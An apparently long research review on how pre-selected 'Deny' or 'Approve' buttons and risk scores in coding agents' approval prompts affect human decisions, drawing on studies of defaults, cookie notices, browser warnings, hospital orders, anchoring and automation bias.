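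Strong over-adherence can cancel the benefit of advice when the person gives up good evidence of their own for weaker evidence from the machine. McLaughlin and Spiess use such a case to prove the second half of Proposition 2. They also point out that the effect is larger for noisy decisions. Someone who is sure of the answer isn't worried about making a mistake, so the extra loss doesn't change their decision.

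### Testing the rule "always default to the safe option"

Microsoft's old checklist calls for pre-selecting the safest value whenever safety is a factor. In the model, this means recommending "Deny" for every action. Because the recommendation never varies, it contains no information, but it can still make people reluctant to go against it. In the worked example with $\Delta_{II} = 4$, the person approves only up to $H = 0.125$, and the expected loss is about 0.406, compared with 0.375 with no default.

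The result depends on two assumptions, and both are doubtful for coding agents.

The model assumes that the person and the designer agree about the basic costs, but McLaughlin and Spiess note that recommendation dependence may improve decisions when they don't. Suppose a harmful command costs 3, but the developer counts only 1 because colleagues will bear most of the damage. The developer then approves commands with up to a 50 percent chance of harm, for an expected loss of 0.5. A constant "Deny" default with $\Delta_{II} = 2$ brings the cut-off back to 25 percent and the loss back to 0.375.

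Another assumption of the model is that people think about each case. For someone who presses Return without reading, a fixed default becomes the decision, and "Deny" is the better default only if the base rate is above $p^*$. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, allowing a dangerous action would have to be more than 999 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If one force-push in 20 were dangerous, it would only have to be more than 19 times as bad. Pre-selecting "Deny" for force-pushes is therefore much easier to defend than pre-selecting it for every command an agent proposes.

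### The best advice and the best automatic decision

It is natural to build a risk-driven default by asking what the machine should do if it had to decide alone, and then highlighting that answer. In the worked example, the machine acting alone should deny whenever $M$ is above 0.25. As advice to a thoughtful person, the best threshold is 0.5. Each threshold does badly at the other's job:

| "Deny" recommended when | Expected loss if the person combines the advice with their own evidence | Expected loss if the person accepts every default |
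| --- | --- | --- |
| $M$ is above 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.375 |
| $M$ is above 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |

A machine that decides alone needs a cautious threshold, because nobody will correct it. When the machine only advises a person, the best threshold is the one that gives them the most information about what they can't see, which here means splitting the machine's evidence evenly. The designer therefore has to guess how people will respond to the default before choosing a threshold.

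Proposition 7 matters little in this example. With $\Delta_{II} = 4$, the best threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.52, and the expected loss falls only from 0.1953 to 0.1950. How often people follow the advice without thinking matters more than fine-tuning the threshold.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, reach a similar conclusion for sequences of decisions in which people follow the advice only part of the time. They identify an exception when a person either follows the advice throughout or ignores it throughout. The best advice is then the same as the best automatic policy, however likely the person is to follow it. Ignored advice has no effect, so the designer can plan for the case in which the person follows it.

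*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) provides the clearest demonstration. McLaughlin and Spiess, who had earlier developed the recommendation-dependence model, ran a preregistered hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants and could earn $2 if a randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of those in sales and 40 percent of those in communications. Participants could see a chart of how role and type determined quality, and an explanation of the algorithm they had been given.

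For applicants of type E, the best advice differed from the best decision. At least half of them were good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire them. But the good ones included engineers, whom participants already knew to hire, and most of the type E applicants in sales and communications were bad. The useful advice for type E was therefore "don't hire", which participants could overrule for engineers.

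| Advice | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's own best decision | 76.2% |
| The same, but "don't hire" for type E | 81.6% |

Changing the advice for one type in five added more than five percentage points and beat the roughly 76 percent that the algorithm could achieve alone. Participants went against this advice more often (25.6 percent of the time versus 19.7 percent), so a designer who picked the system with the lower override rate would have chosen the worse one.

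The experiment varied a written recommendation, with no pre-selected button and no blame for overriding the advice, so it doesn't measure $\Delta_I$ or $\Delta_{II}$. But it shows that people can overrule advice sensibly when they know what information the algorithm lacks. About 39 percent of those who received advice got at least one comprehension question about their algorithm wrong, and the results were stronger among the rest.

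Designers rarely have a chart of what users know. For that situation, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule that looks for the mistakes people make unaided. Translated to an agent's prompts, it works like this for each kind of action:

1. Among the actions that users approve without advice, find the share that are harmful. If it is above $p^*$, recommend "Deny".
2. Among those they deny without advice, find the share that are harmless. If it is above $1 - p^*$, recommend "Approve".
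3. If neither holds, recommend nothing. If both hold, make the recommendation with the larger expected gain.

This rule has the best guaranteed result if people are at least as likely to take advice when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right, and if a prompt without advice leaves them no worse off than before. It would be hard to apply to agents, because a denied command never runs and nobody learns whether it was harmless. But it does suggest that a default would be useful almost entirely for preventing mistaken approvals. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, so a highlighted "Approve" has very few mistaken refusals to correct.

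One experiment seems to favour using the same threshold as if the model were deciding alone. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Some saw a model's full risk score, and others learned only whether it was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 percent. The 50 percent cut-off, where the model alone would switch its decision, worked best. It raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the full score and by 6 over no AI.

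The results probably differ because of what the people knew. In the loan experiment, the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the model's prediction of repayment, so the best they could do was close to following the model. A developer using a coding agent may likewise know nothing useful about an unfamiliar shell command, in which case the loan result is the better guide. But the developer has information the classifier lacks about what they meant to authorise, and the hiring result fits that question better.

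### Leaving the recommendation out

If a recommendation distorts close decisions, one remedy is to omit it when the model's prediction is uncertain. A confirmation dialog would then pre-select an answer only for very high or very low scores.

McLaughlin and Spiess first add a neutral message, "don't know", to the two recommendations. If this message carries no extra loss, Proposition 8 guarantees that some rule does at least as well as the better of the person alone and the machine alone, which is not guaranteed when advice is limited to the two recommendations.

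In the worked example, dividing the machine's evidence into equal thirds lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.125 for a person without recommendation dependence. For a person with recommendation dependence ($\Delta_{II} = 4$), using the best thresholds, it falls from 0.195 to 0.128. The second reduction is slightly larger (0.067 against 0.0625), as the theory predicts, but nearly all of it comes from three messages carrying more information than two.

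Hiding a score that people would otherwise have seen is a stricter test, because it removes information. In the paper's second example, both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and the chance of harm is the average of $H$ and $M$. The person sees the machine's full risk score and treats anything above 50 percent as advice to deny. With $\Delta_{II} = 2$, they always follow that advice, however harmless their own evidence makes the action look. They deny even at 51 percent, a score that gives almost no information about the action.

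Perfect use of the score would give an expected loss of 0.333. Over-adherence raises it to 0.354. If the system hides every score between about 40 and 60 percent, the person relies on their own evidence in those cases and the loss falls to 0.340, which removes about two-thirds of the increase. Hiding those scores from a person without recommendation dependence would only make their decisions worse.

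The calculation assumes people know that a missing label means a middling score. A developer used to red labels might think it means the action is safe.

The experimental evidence on withholding recommendations is mixed. The hiring game had two further groups, whose algorithms made no recommendation for applicants of types B and C. These gaps raised accuracy from 76.2 to 78.8 percent when the algorithm otherwise recommended its own best decisions, but made no clear difference when it otherwise gave the better advice (81.6 percent with full advice, 80.1 percent with the gaps). A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the gaps and made only one mistake in 25, so McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complicated rule was harder to use. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which advice given only when it was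 likely to help led to better decisions than fixed approaches to advising. People also responded more positively to the advice they received.

That response may depend on who the user is. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that advised on only some. They chose those decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from the experience of using a selective adviser. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, apparently because they had less of it to reconcile with their own views, while other people tended to accept less. If over-adherence is the problem, greater acceptance among confident developers may not be an improvement, though the advice in this experiment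 was always sound.

A more basic objection is that people may not over-adhere at all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's probability. They gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. For cases that people had to decide, showing the full probability worked best, and a three-level "stoplight" did about as well. The loan specialists, however, did worse with a full score than with a simple cut-off.

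These participants saw a score, but no answer was highlighted and they didn't have to explain their decisions to a superior, so the study doesn't show how strongly a pre-selected "Deny" would influence them. Its results are still evidence against hiding scores as a general policy.

The same experiment also tested an arrangement similar to that of current coding agents, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. If that carries over to agents, a product that already filters out the clear cases would lose little by pre-selecting neither button on the remaining prompts.

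## Why people keep a pre-selected option: effort, endorsement and visual emphasis

A threshold for switching the default matters only if the option a dialog highlights affects what people choose. Psychologists have proposed three ways a default can change a choice, and all three could affect a developer who sees "Deny" pre-selected for a force-push.

One reason people keep a pre-selected option is that it takes less effort. When "Deny" is pre-selected, a person can press Return to deny the command but must move to another button to approve it. The default can also save thought, because a person may consider only whether "Deny" is acceptable, without comparing it with "Approve".

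A default also works through endorsement, when people take it as advice from whoever designed the choice. They are less likely to keep it if they suspect that the designer's aims differ from their own.

The remaining reason people keep a pre-selected option is endowment. The pre-selected answer becomes the reference point, so moving away from it feels like a loss. Approving feels like putting the shared history at risk when "Deny" is pre-selected, and denying feels like giving up the tidy repository when "Approve" is. The loss-aversion version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model is based on the same idea.

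### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each comparison tested an opt-out version of a choice, in which the option applies unless the person declines it, against an opt-in version. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

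Effects varied widely around the average. Defaults had a significant positive effect in 46 comparisons, no significant effect in ten and a significant negative effect in two. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the spread reflects real differences between studies instead of sampling error, was 98 percent. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and seemed to have weaker effects on environmental ones. These results give a designer little basis for predicting the effect in a new kind of dialog.

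Comparing opt-in with opt-out also doesn't show how much each default affects people's choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts an online experiment on organ donation in which 82 percent of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42 percent when not donating was the default, and 79 percent when there was no default. Compared with having no default, pre-selecting "donate" raised agreement by three percentage points, while pre-selecting "don't donate" lowered it by 37.

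Something similar may hold for coding agents. Claude Code users already approve nearly every prompt, so highlighting "Deny" could change far more outcomes than highlighting "Approve". The analogy to organ donation is loose, because many people have never thought about donation before they see the form, whereas a developer usually wants the agent to finish the job.

### Does the effect survive correction for publication bias?

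Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates the average effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that finds gaps in the pattern of results and fills them with estimated studies. The method added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80, which would mean that the missing studies had found larger effects. They advised caution about a related test because it is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

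Later work on nudges, the broader family of changes in how choices are presented, reached a much less favourable result. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different and larger collection of studies, whose average effect was 0.43 before correction. Averaging over several models of publication bias reduced it to 0.04. For "structure" interventions, the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. It was 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. The intervals around these last two estimates run from zero to above 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this category undecided.

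This is a good reason to doubt that a typical default moves choices by 27 points, but it doesn't correct the 0.68, because the studies are different and "structure" covers more than defaults. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a more recent synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, in which the average effect of nudges was also indistinguishable from zero after correction. That synthesis found no robust way to predict which nudges succeed.

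Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average near zero can hide many real effects. About 91 percent of the published estimates in the collection were positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so an estimated centre near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. A skewed distribution, in which most nudges do little and a few do a lot, would produce similar results. Under Maier and colleagues' model, the positive effects average 0.26.

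The point about variation is sound, but the 0.26 average is less useful than it seems. The positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the curve is centred on zero, and a designer can't know in advance which half a new dialog will fall in. The designer of an approval prompt therefore needs to measure the default's effect in that prompt. Direct experiments on dialogs are a better starting point than any of these averages.

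### Which route does the work

Jachimowicz and colleagues also asked whether defaults are stronger when they use more of the three routes. Few of the original studies had measured the routes, so two trained coders read each design and rated how much it relied on each route.

| Route | Coders' scale | Change in effect per point | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement | 0 to 2 | +0.32 | 0.038 |
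| Endowment | 0 to 1 | +0.31 | 0.044 |
| Ease | 0 to 2 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, a default that people read as clear advice has an effect 0.64 standard deviations larger than one that carries no advice, and making a default harder to change does not increase its effect. This would matter for risk-driven defaults because a highlight that moves with a model's score looks much more like advice than one that never changes.

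The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The p-value for endowment rose to 0.081 under a method that accounts for some studies contributing several results. The coders agreed only moderately in their ratings of endorsement and ease. Each of the three estimates has a standard error of 0.15, so the gap of 0.37 between endorsement and ease has a standard error of roughly 0.21 if the two are independent, which is too large to establish that endorsement matters more. Even with the ratings and the study characteristics in the model, I² was 92 percent.

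Ratings of ease could also miss an effect that experiments detect easily. If changing the default took one tick in nearly all of these studies, the data would show little about what happens when it takes several clicks. Studies of cookie notices have varied the number of clicks.

### Cookie notices: emphasis, pre-selection and hidden options

Cookie notices resemble an agent's approval prompts in that they interrupt someone who wants to get on with another task, and most people answer them in seconds. However, the stakes of each answer are lower, and no model scores the request. Experiments on cookie notices therefore test visual emphasis, pre-selected options and effort, but not risk scores or advice based on them.

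In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary lowered the rate of consent. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They attribute this to habit, arguing that years of compulsory agreements had taught people to click through anything that looked like one. Making acceptance the default, by itself, seems to have had a small effect of about five percentage points, judging by a comparison in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019).

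In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the consent notice on a German shopping site. Their second experiment divided about 36,400 visitors among nine designs. Two comparisons between these designs separate the effect of a highlighted button from that of a pre-ticked box.

| What visitors did | Plain version | Nudging version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked "Accept" on a notice with no "Decline" button | 39.2% on mobile, 21.1% on desktop | 50.8% on mobile, 26.9% on desktop (button highlighted) |
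| Accepted every category or company listed | Under 0.1% | About 30% on mobile, 10% on desktop (boxes pre-ticked) |

Highlighting the button raised acceptance by 6 to 12 points. People could only accept, ignore or close the notice, so much of this increase may reflect how many people responded at all. The plain version also showed "Accept" as a text link, so the two versions differed in the form of the control as well as its colour.

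Pre-ticking the boxes had a much larger effect relative to the starting rate, which was almost zero. This may simply be because a visitor who wants the notice gone presses "Submit", and the boxes determine which choices that submits. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in an experiment with 167 people. Colour highlighting, a social cue or a timer made no significant difference to which buttons people clicked, but fewer people accepted tracking when the settings started in the "off" position. Cursor's pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box works in the same way.

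Highlighting "Accept" has little effect on how many people accept when "Decline" is also on screen. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, reviewed three earlier studies of this design. In the study by Utz and colleagues, about 79 percent accepted with the highlight and 72 percent without it, but nobody had tested this difference for significance. The other two studies found no significant difference.

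In an experiment with 3,947 people in France, Bielova and colleagues found that highlighting "Decline" had a substantial effect, and that designs could influence people's answers to a neutral notice shown soon afterwards. Highlighting "Accept" may have less effect because, as with organ donation, most people accept anyway. If so, a red label and a highlighted "Deny" should change more answers than a highlighted "Approve". A mistaken "Deny" might also make the developer warier of the next prompt.

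In the largest realistic test, visual emphasis mattered less than the design of most websites would suggest. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, paid Americans to install a browser extension that replaced cookie notices on thousands of sites and carried out their choices. With a neutral notice, 61 percent accepted all cookies during a week of ordinary browsing. Putting "Accept" at the top of the list raised acceptance by at most 3.8 percent, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2 percent. Hiding "Reject" behind a settings menu cut rejections by 9.4 percent in ordinary browsing and by 17.8 percent on sites the researchers asked people to visit.

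Effort does matter here, even if the coders' ratings suggest otherwise. But people may also think the designer advises against a hidden option, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of effort. A default that a developer can reverse with one visible button is more like the greyed-out notice than the one with the hidden option, and its effect could be just as small.

### Keeping a default without understanding it

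People who keep a default may have made an informed decision or a mistake. In Farronato and colleagues' data, closing the cookie notice without choosing was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. About 52 percent of participants believed this rejected cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance, so these participants misunderstood the default. Agent products could cause the same confusion if closing a prompt denies the action in one product and leaves it waiting in another.

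Machuletz and Böhme measured what people remembered. They asked 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany to search for a flight on a site that first opened a cookie dialog. One group saw three unticked boxes, a plain "Confirm selection" button and a yellow button labelled "Select all and confirm". The control group saw the same boxes but no highlighted button.

With the yellow button, 54 percent of participants consented to all three purposes, compared with 23 percent in the control group. In the yellow-button group, 73.5 percent correctly recalled what they had agreed to, compared with 90 percent of the control group. Among those who had clicked the yellow button, 55.6 percent did. Their regret rose once the researchers told them what they had accepted, while the control group's regret did not change significantly.

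Some of them had tried to choose for themselves. Across this group and a third group, which saw a similar button with a single box, 19 of the 55 people who clicked the highlighted button had ticked a box first. In the three-box dialog, the button overrode whatever they had selected.

The yellow button in this experiment was brighter, replaced several clicks with one, and did something a hurried reader might not expect. Because these changes were tested together, the experiment can't show how much of the 31-point difference came from colour. But it shows that a design can change what people agree to and leave many of them unable to say what they agreed to. A simple check for an agent's prompt would be to ask developers, a minute after they approve a command, which command it was.

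### Browser warnings that promote the safe choice

Browser warnings are a closer match for a highlighted "Deny" than cookie notices are, because they use the same techniques to protect the user, while cookie notices usually push people towards what the website wants. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the page that Google Chrome shows when it can't establish a secure connection to a website. The warning might mean that someone is intercepting the traffic, or only that the site's owner made a configuration error.

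The old design gave the safe and unsafe choices equal visual emphasis. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button, and users who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then a grey text link. Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design. They also rewrote the text in plainer language, and tested the old design with the new text to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Users who stayed safe |
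| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

Better wording accounted for about one point of the improvement and the design for about 26. When Google released the grey version to all users, the share who stayed safe rose from 37 to 62 percent, measured over more than 20 million warnings both before and after the release. It was still 61 percent several months later. But most people saw no more than one of these warnings a month, so that stability is weak evidence about a developer who answers dozens of prompts in an afternoon and may stop reading them.

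The design change combined emphasis with effort, since the unsafe choice now took an extra click. Earlier experiments had found that hurdles of this kind raised adherence by 2 to 15 percent, depending on how complex they were. If those figures apply here, effort alone doesn't explain the result, and the blue button must also have contributed. This inference is rough because the earlier experiments used different warnings. It is also hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of colour in cookie notices, unless people are more willing to follow a browser's advice on security than a website's on tracking. Endorsement would predict that difference, because people have more reason to think the browser's advice serves their interests.

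Users complied far more often but understood little more. The researchers collected 7,537 short survey responses about the text of various browser warnings. In one question, they asked whether ignoring the warning might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the user's email. With the new text, 49.2 percent correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7 percent with the old text, but guessing would have scored 50 percent. When asked what an attacker could see on a bank's website, 18 percent picked bank statements with either text, and most people thought everything was at risk.

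Felt and colleagues primarily wanted users to understand the warning, and treated compliance as the fallback. They could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the 26-point rise in compliance includes people who turned away from harmless sites. This is probably acceptable for a browser, because missing a page usually does little harm. In an approval prompt, the same design would block more dangerous commands, but also more harmless ones that the model had scored as dangerous. Developers are asked to approve commands so that they can tell the two apart, which they can't do if they don't understand the danger.

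### Defaults in hospital orders

*Default Palliative Care Consultation for Hospitalized Older Adults With Serious Illness* (Courtright et al., 2024) describes a trial in 11 American hospitals, where expert users made decisions with higher stakes. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help patients decide what they want from treatment. Doctors ordinarily had to order a consultation with these specialists. During the intervention, the system ordered the consultation automatically and the doctor could cancel it.

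The default raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 16.6 to 43.9 percent, but it did not change length of stay in hospital, the trial's primary outcome. The 27-point rise matches the average in the meta-analysis. Compliance was far from automatic, since more than half of the eligible patients had no consultation even though an order was the default.

No model took part in selecting these patients. They were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia, so their age and diagnosis determined who was eligible. In the terms used for software, this is a fixed default for a type of case. The trial supports the claim that defaults can influence experts at work, but it can't show whether doctors would treat an order differently if they knew that a risk score had triggered it. (A separate hospital trial tested active choice, in which clinicians must pick an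 answer.)

In a trial with cancer clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, Manz and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received weekly emails that listed their high-risk patients and compared their record of conversations about goals and wishes with their peers'. They also got a text message reminder on the day of an appointment, unless they had opted out for that patient. Among high-risk patients, the share of visits with such a conversation rose from 3.6 to 15.2 percent.

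By default, clinicians in the trial received a text message reminder, but they still had to start the conversation themselves. Ease is therefore an unlikely explanation, because keeping the default saved them none of that work. Clinicians may have taken the model's choice of patients as advice, the message may have come at the right moment, and the comparison with peers may have added pressure. The trial tested these together, so it cannot separate their effects.

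A trial registered as NCT06629142 comes closer to a risk-driven default. When a model's estimate of a patient's mortality risk reaches 95 percent, a palliative care consultation is ordered by default, and the order stands unless the clinician cancels it. The trial would therefore mainly test defaults for which the model is nearly certain, whereas an approval dialog may use a far lower threshold.

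### Does a visible score make the default more persuasive?

A score beside the highlighted button could strengthen the implied endorsement. A developer may dismiss an unexplained "Deny" as the designer's habitual caution, but the same button next to "high risk" looks like a judgement about this particular command. The label also rules out the interpretation that "Deny" is highlighted just because most people choose it.

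But showing the score could instead weaken the influence of the default. The highlight is the user's only clue to the model's assessment when the score is hidden, but once the score is visible, the highlight adds only that it crossed the designer's threshold. A developer who sees "26 percent risk" beside a highlighted "Deny" can tell that the decision was close and may feel freer to override it, whereas a score of 95 percent would make the highlighted button harder to ignore. The effect of showing the score probably depends on its value, so an average over all prompts could hide these differences.

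Comparing a bare dialog with one that has both a score and a default would not settle this, because the score can change people's minds about the danger by itself. An experiment needs four versions of the same prompt. Suppose developers deny a set of risky commands at these rates (the numbers are invented):

| | No button highlighted | "Deny" highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score hidden | 10% | 25% |
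| Score shown | 40% | 70% |

The highlighted default adds 15 points to the denial rate when the score is hidden and 30 when it is visible, so in this example the score strengthens the default's effect. If the denial rate with both features were 45 percent, the default would add only 5 points when the score is visible, and the score would replace most of the default's effect. In both cases the dialog with both features has the highest denial rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

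The experiment would also need harmless commands with high scores. If the score and the highlight together raise denials equally for harmful and harmless commands, developers are following the model more closely without judging any better. A better result would be that they deny more of the harmful commands and still approve the harmless ones with high scores.

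## Anchoring and automation bias when the answer is already filled in

A developer who wrongly keeps a highlighted "Deny" may have read the command and judged it too harshly, which anchoring can cause, or may not have read it at all, which automation bias can cause. Getting developers to look at the command for longer would help with automation bias but might do little about anchoring.

### Anchoring shifts the estimate

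Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

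The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The correct answer is 40,320. A developer who judges a command before seeing its risk score therefore has their own first guess as an anchor.

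A risk score contains information, unlike the random number from the wheel in the classic anchoring experiment, so a developer who reads "87 percent risk" should raise their estimate. The shift is an error only if it is larger than the score's accuracy justifies, so measuring the error requires knowing how accurate the score is.

### Automation bias cuts short the search

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but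 the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made what she calls commission errors, following 65 percent of the wrong instructions even though their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

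The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the group without it, because the aid helped on the 88 events it handled properly. Based on these totals, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming the students kept relying on it as much.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

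Someone who makes a commission error may have seen the contradicting gauge and discounted it, or may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. Shown both readings, the students had no general preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. She concluded that commission errors come from failing to check. The choices were hypothetical and unhurried, but they suggest that a dialog should display contrary evidence instead of leaving people to find it. For the `make clean` command, the prompt would print the Makefile's instructions, since a developer who has accepted a "low risk" label has little reason to open the file.

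Reminders to check seem to help little. In a further experiment with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

Trained pilots make these errors as well. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

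### Wrong "Deny" and wrong "Approve"

Suppose a dialog highlights "Deny" for a harmless command and the developer presses Return without reading it. This is a commission error, and it usually wastes some time. If the model misses a dangerous command and the developer approves it because the dialog shows no warning, that is an omission error, and the command does damage. Omission errors are therefore likely to be more harmful in an approval prompt, and they are the kind that Skitka's training failed to reduce.

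When "Approve" is wrongly highlighted, the developer makes two errors at once, overlooking a danger that nothing drew attention to and following a wrong instruction. The highlight could therefore be worse than no label. In Skitka's experiment, students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events, but this is only a hint because the events differed.

Anchoring requires an initial estimate, such as "87 percent" or "high risk", which a highlighted button alone doesn't provide. In a dialog that shows a score and pre-selects an answer, the score can therefore distort the estimates of people who think about the command, while the pre-selected answer can let others respond without thinking about it.

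### Measuring both in the same people

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring and automation bias in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They worked under a time limit for half of the images.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. These cases made up about 7 percent of all assisted estimates. That figure understates how often bad advice changed a correct answer, because the total includes cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. But some estimates near the threshold would probably have changed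 after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

To measure anchoring, they modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Time pressure increased the AI's weight and made the reversals more serious, but not more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

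People can give advice a large weight without being biased. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, giving independent advice about half the weight is generally reasonable, and the AI improved the experts' accuracy on average. Their anchoring measure shows how far advice moved people, but not whether it moved them too far.

### Green and Chen's pre-filled form

The closest direct test of a risk-driven default is a 2019 online experiment that Green and Chen reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial, and another 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to fail to repay a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases, answered on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

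Green and Chen built a risk model for each setting, similar in quality to those that courts and lenders use. Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial model scored the violator higher about 66 percent of the time. For loans, the equivalent figure was 71 percent. They assigned participants at random to six conditions:

- Baseline: the profile alone.
- Plain score: the profile and the model's estimate.
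- Default: the same, with the model's estimate already marked on the answer scale.
- Update: an answer based on the profile alone, then the model's estimate and a chance to answer again.
- Explanation: the model's estimate and the features that had raised or lowered it.
- Feedback: the model's estimate and, after each answer, what had actually happened.

Each answer's score was one minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the case went badly and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction scored 1, and answering 50 percent every time scored 0.75.

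| | Pretrial | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | Not significantly different from plain score | Not significantly different from plain score |
| Update, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Update, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The pre-filled form improved accuracy over Baseline in both settings, but not detectably more than showing the score alone did. A large additional effect would probably have been detected, since Update's pretrial advantage of only 0.008 over the plain score just reached statistical significance with groups of similar size.

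The experiment compared a default with no default when participants could already see the model's estimate, so the pre-selected answer gave them no new information. They could also choose another value with one click. The result probably doesn't apply to dialogs that hide the score or make the answer harder to change.

Average accuracy is also a poor test of passivity. In the pretrial setting, the model was more accurate than its users, so people were more accurate in the conditions where they matched its estimate more often. Pre-filling the form could therefore have improved their scores by making them more passive.

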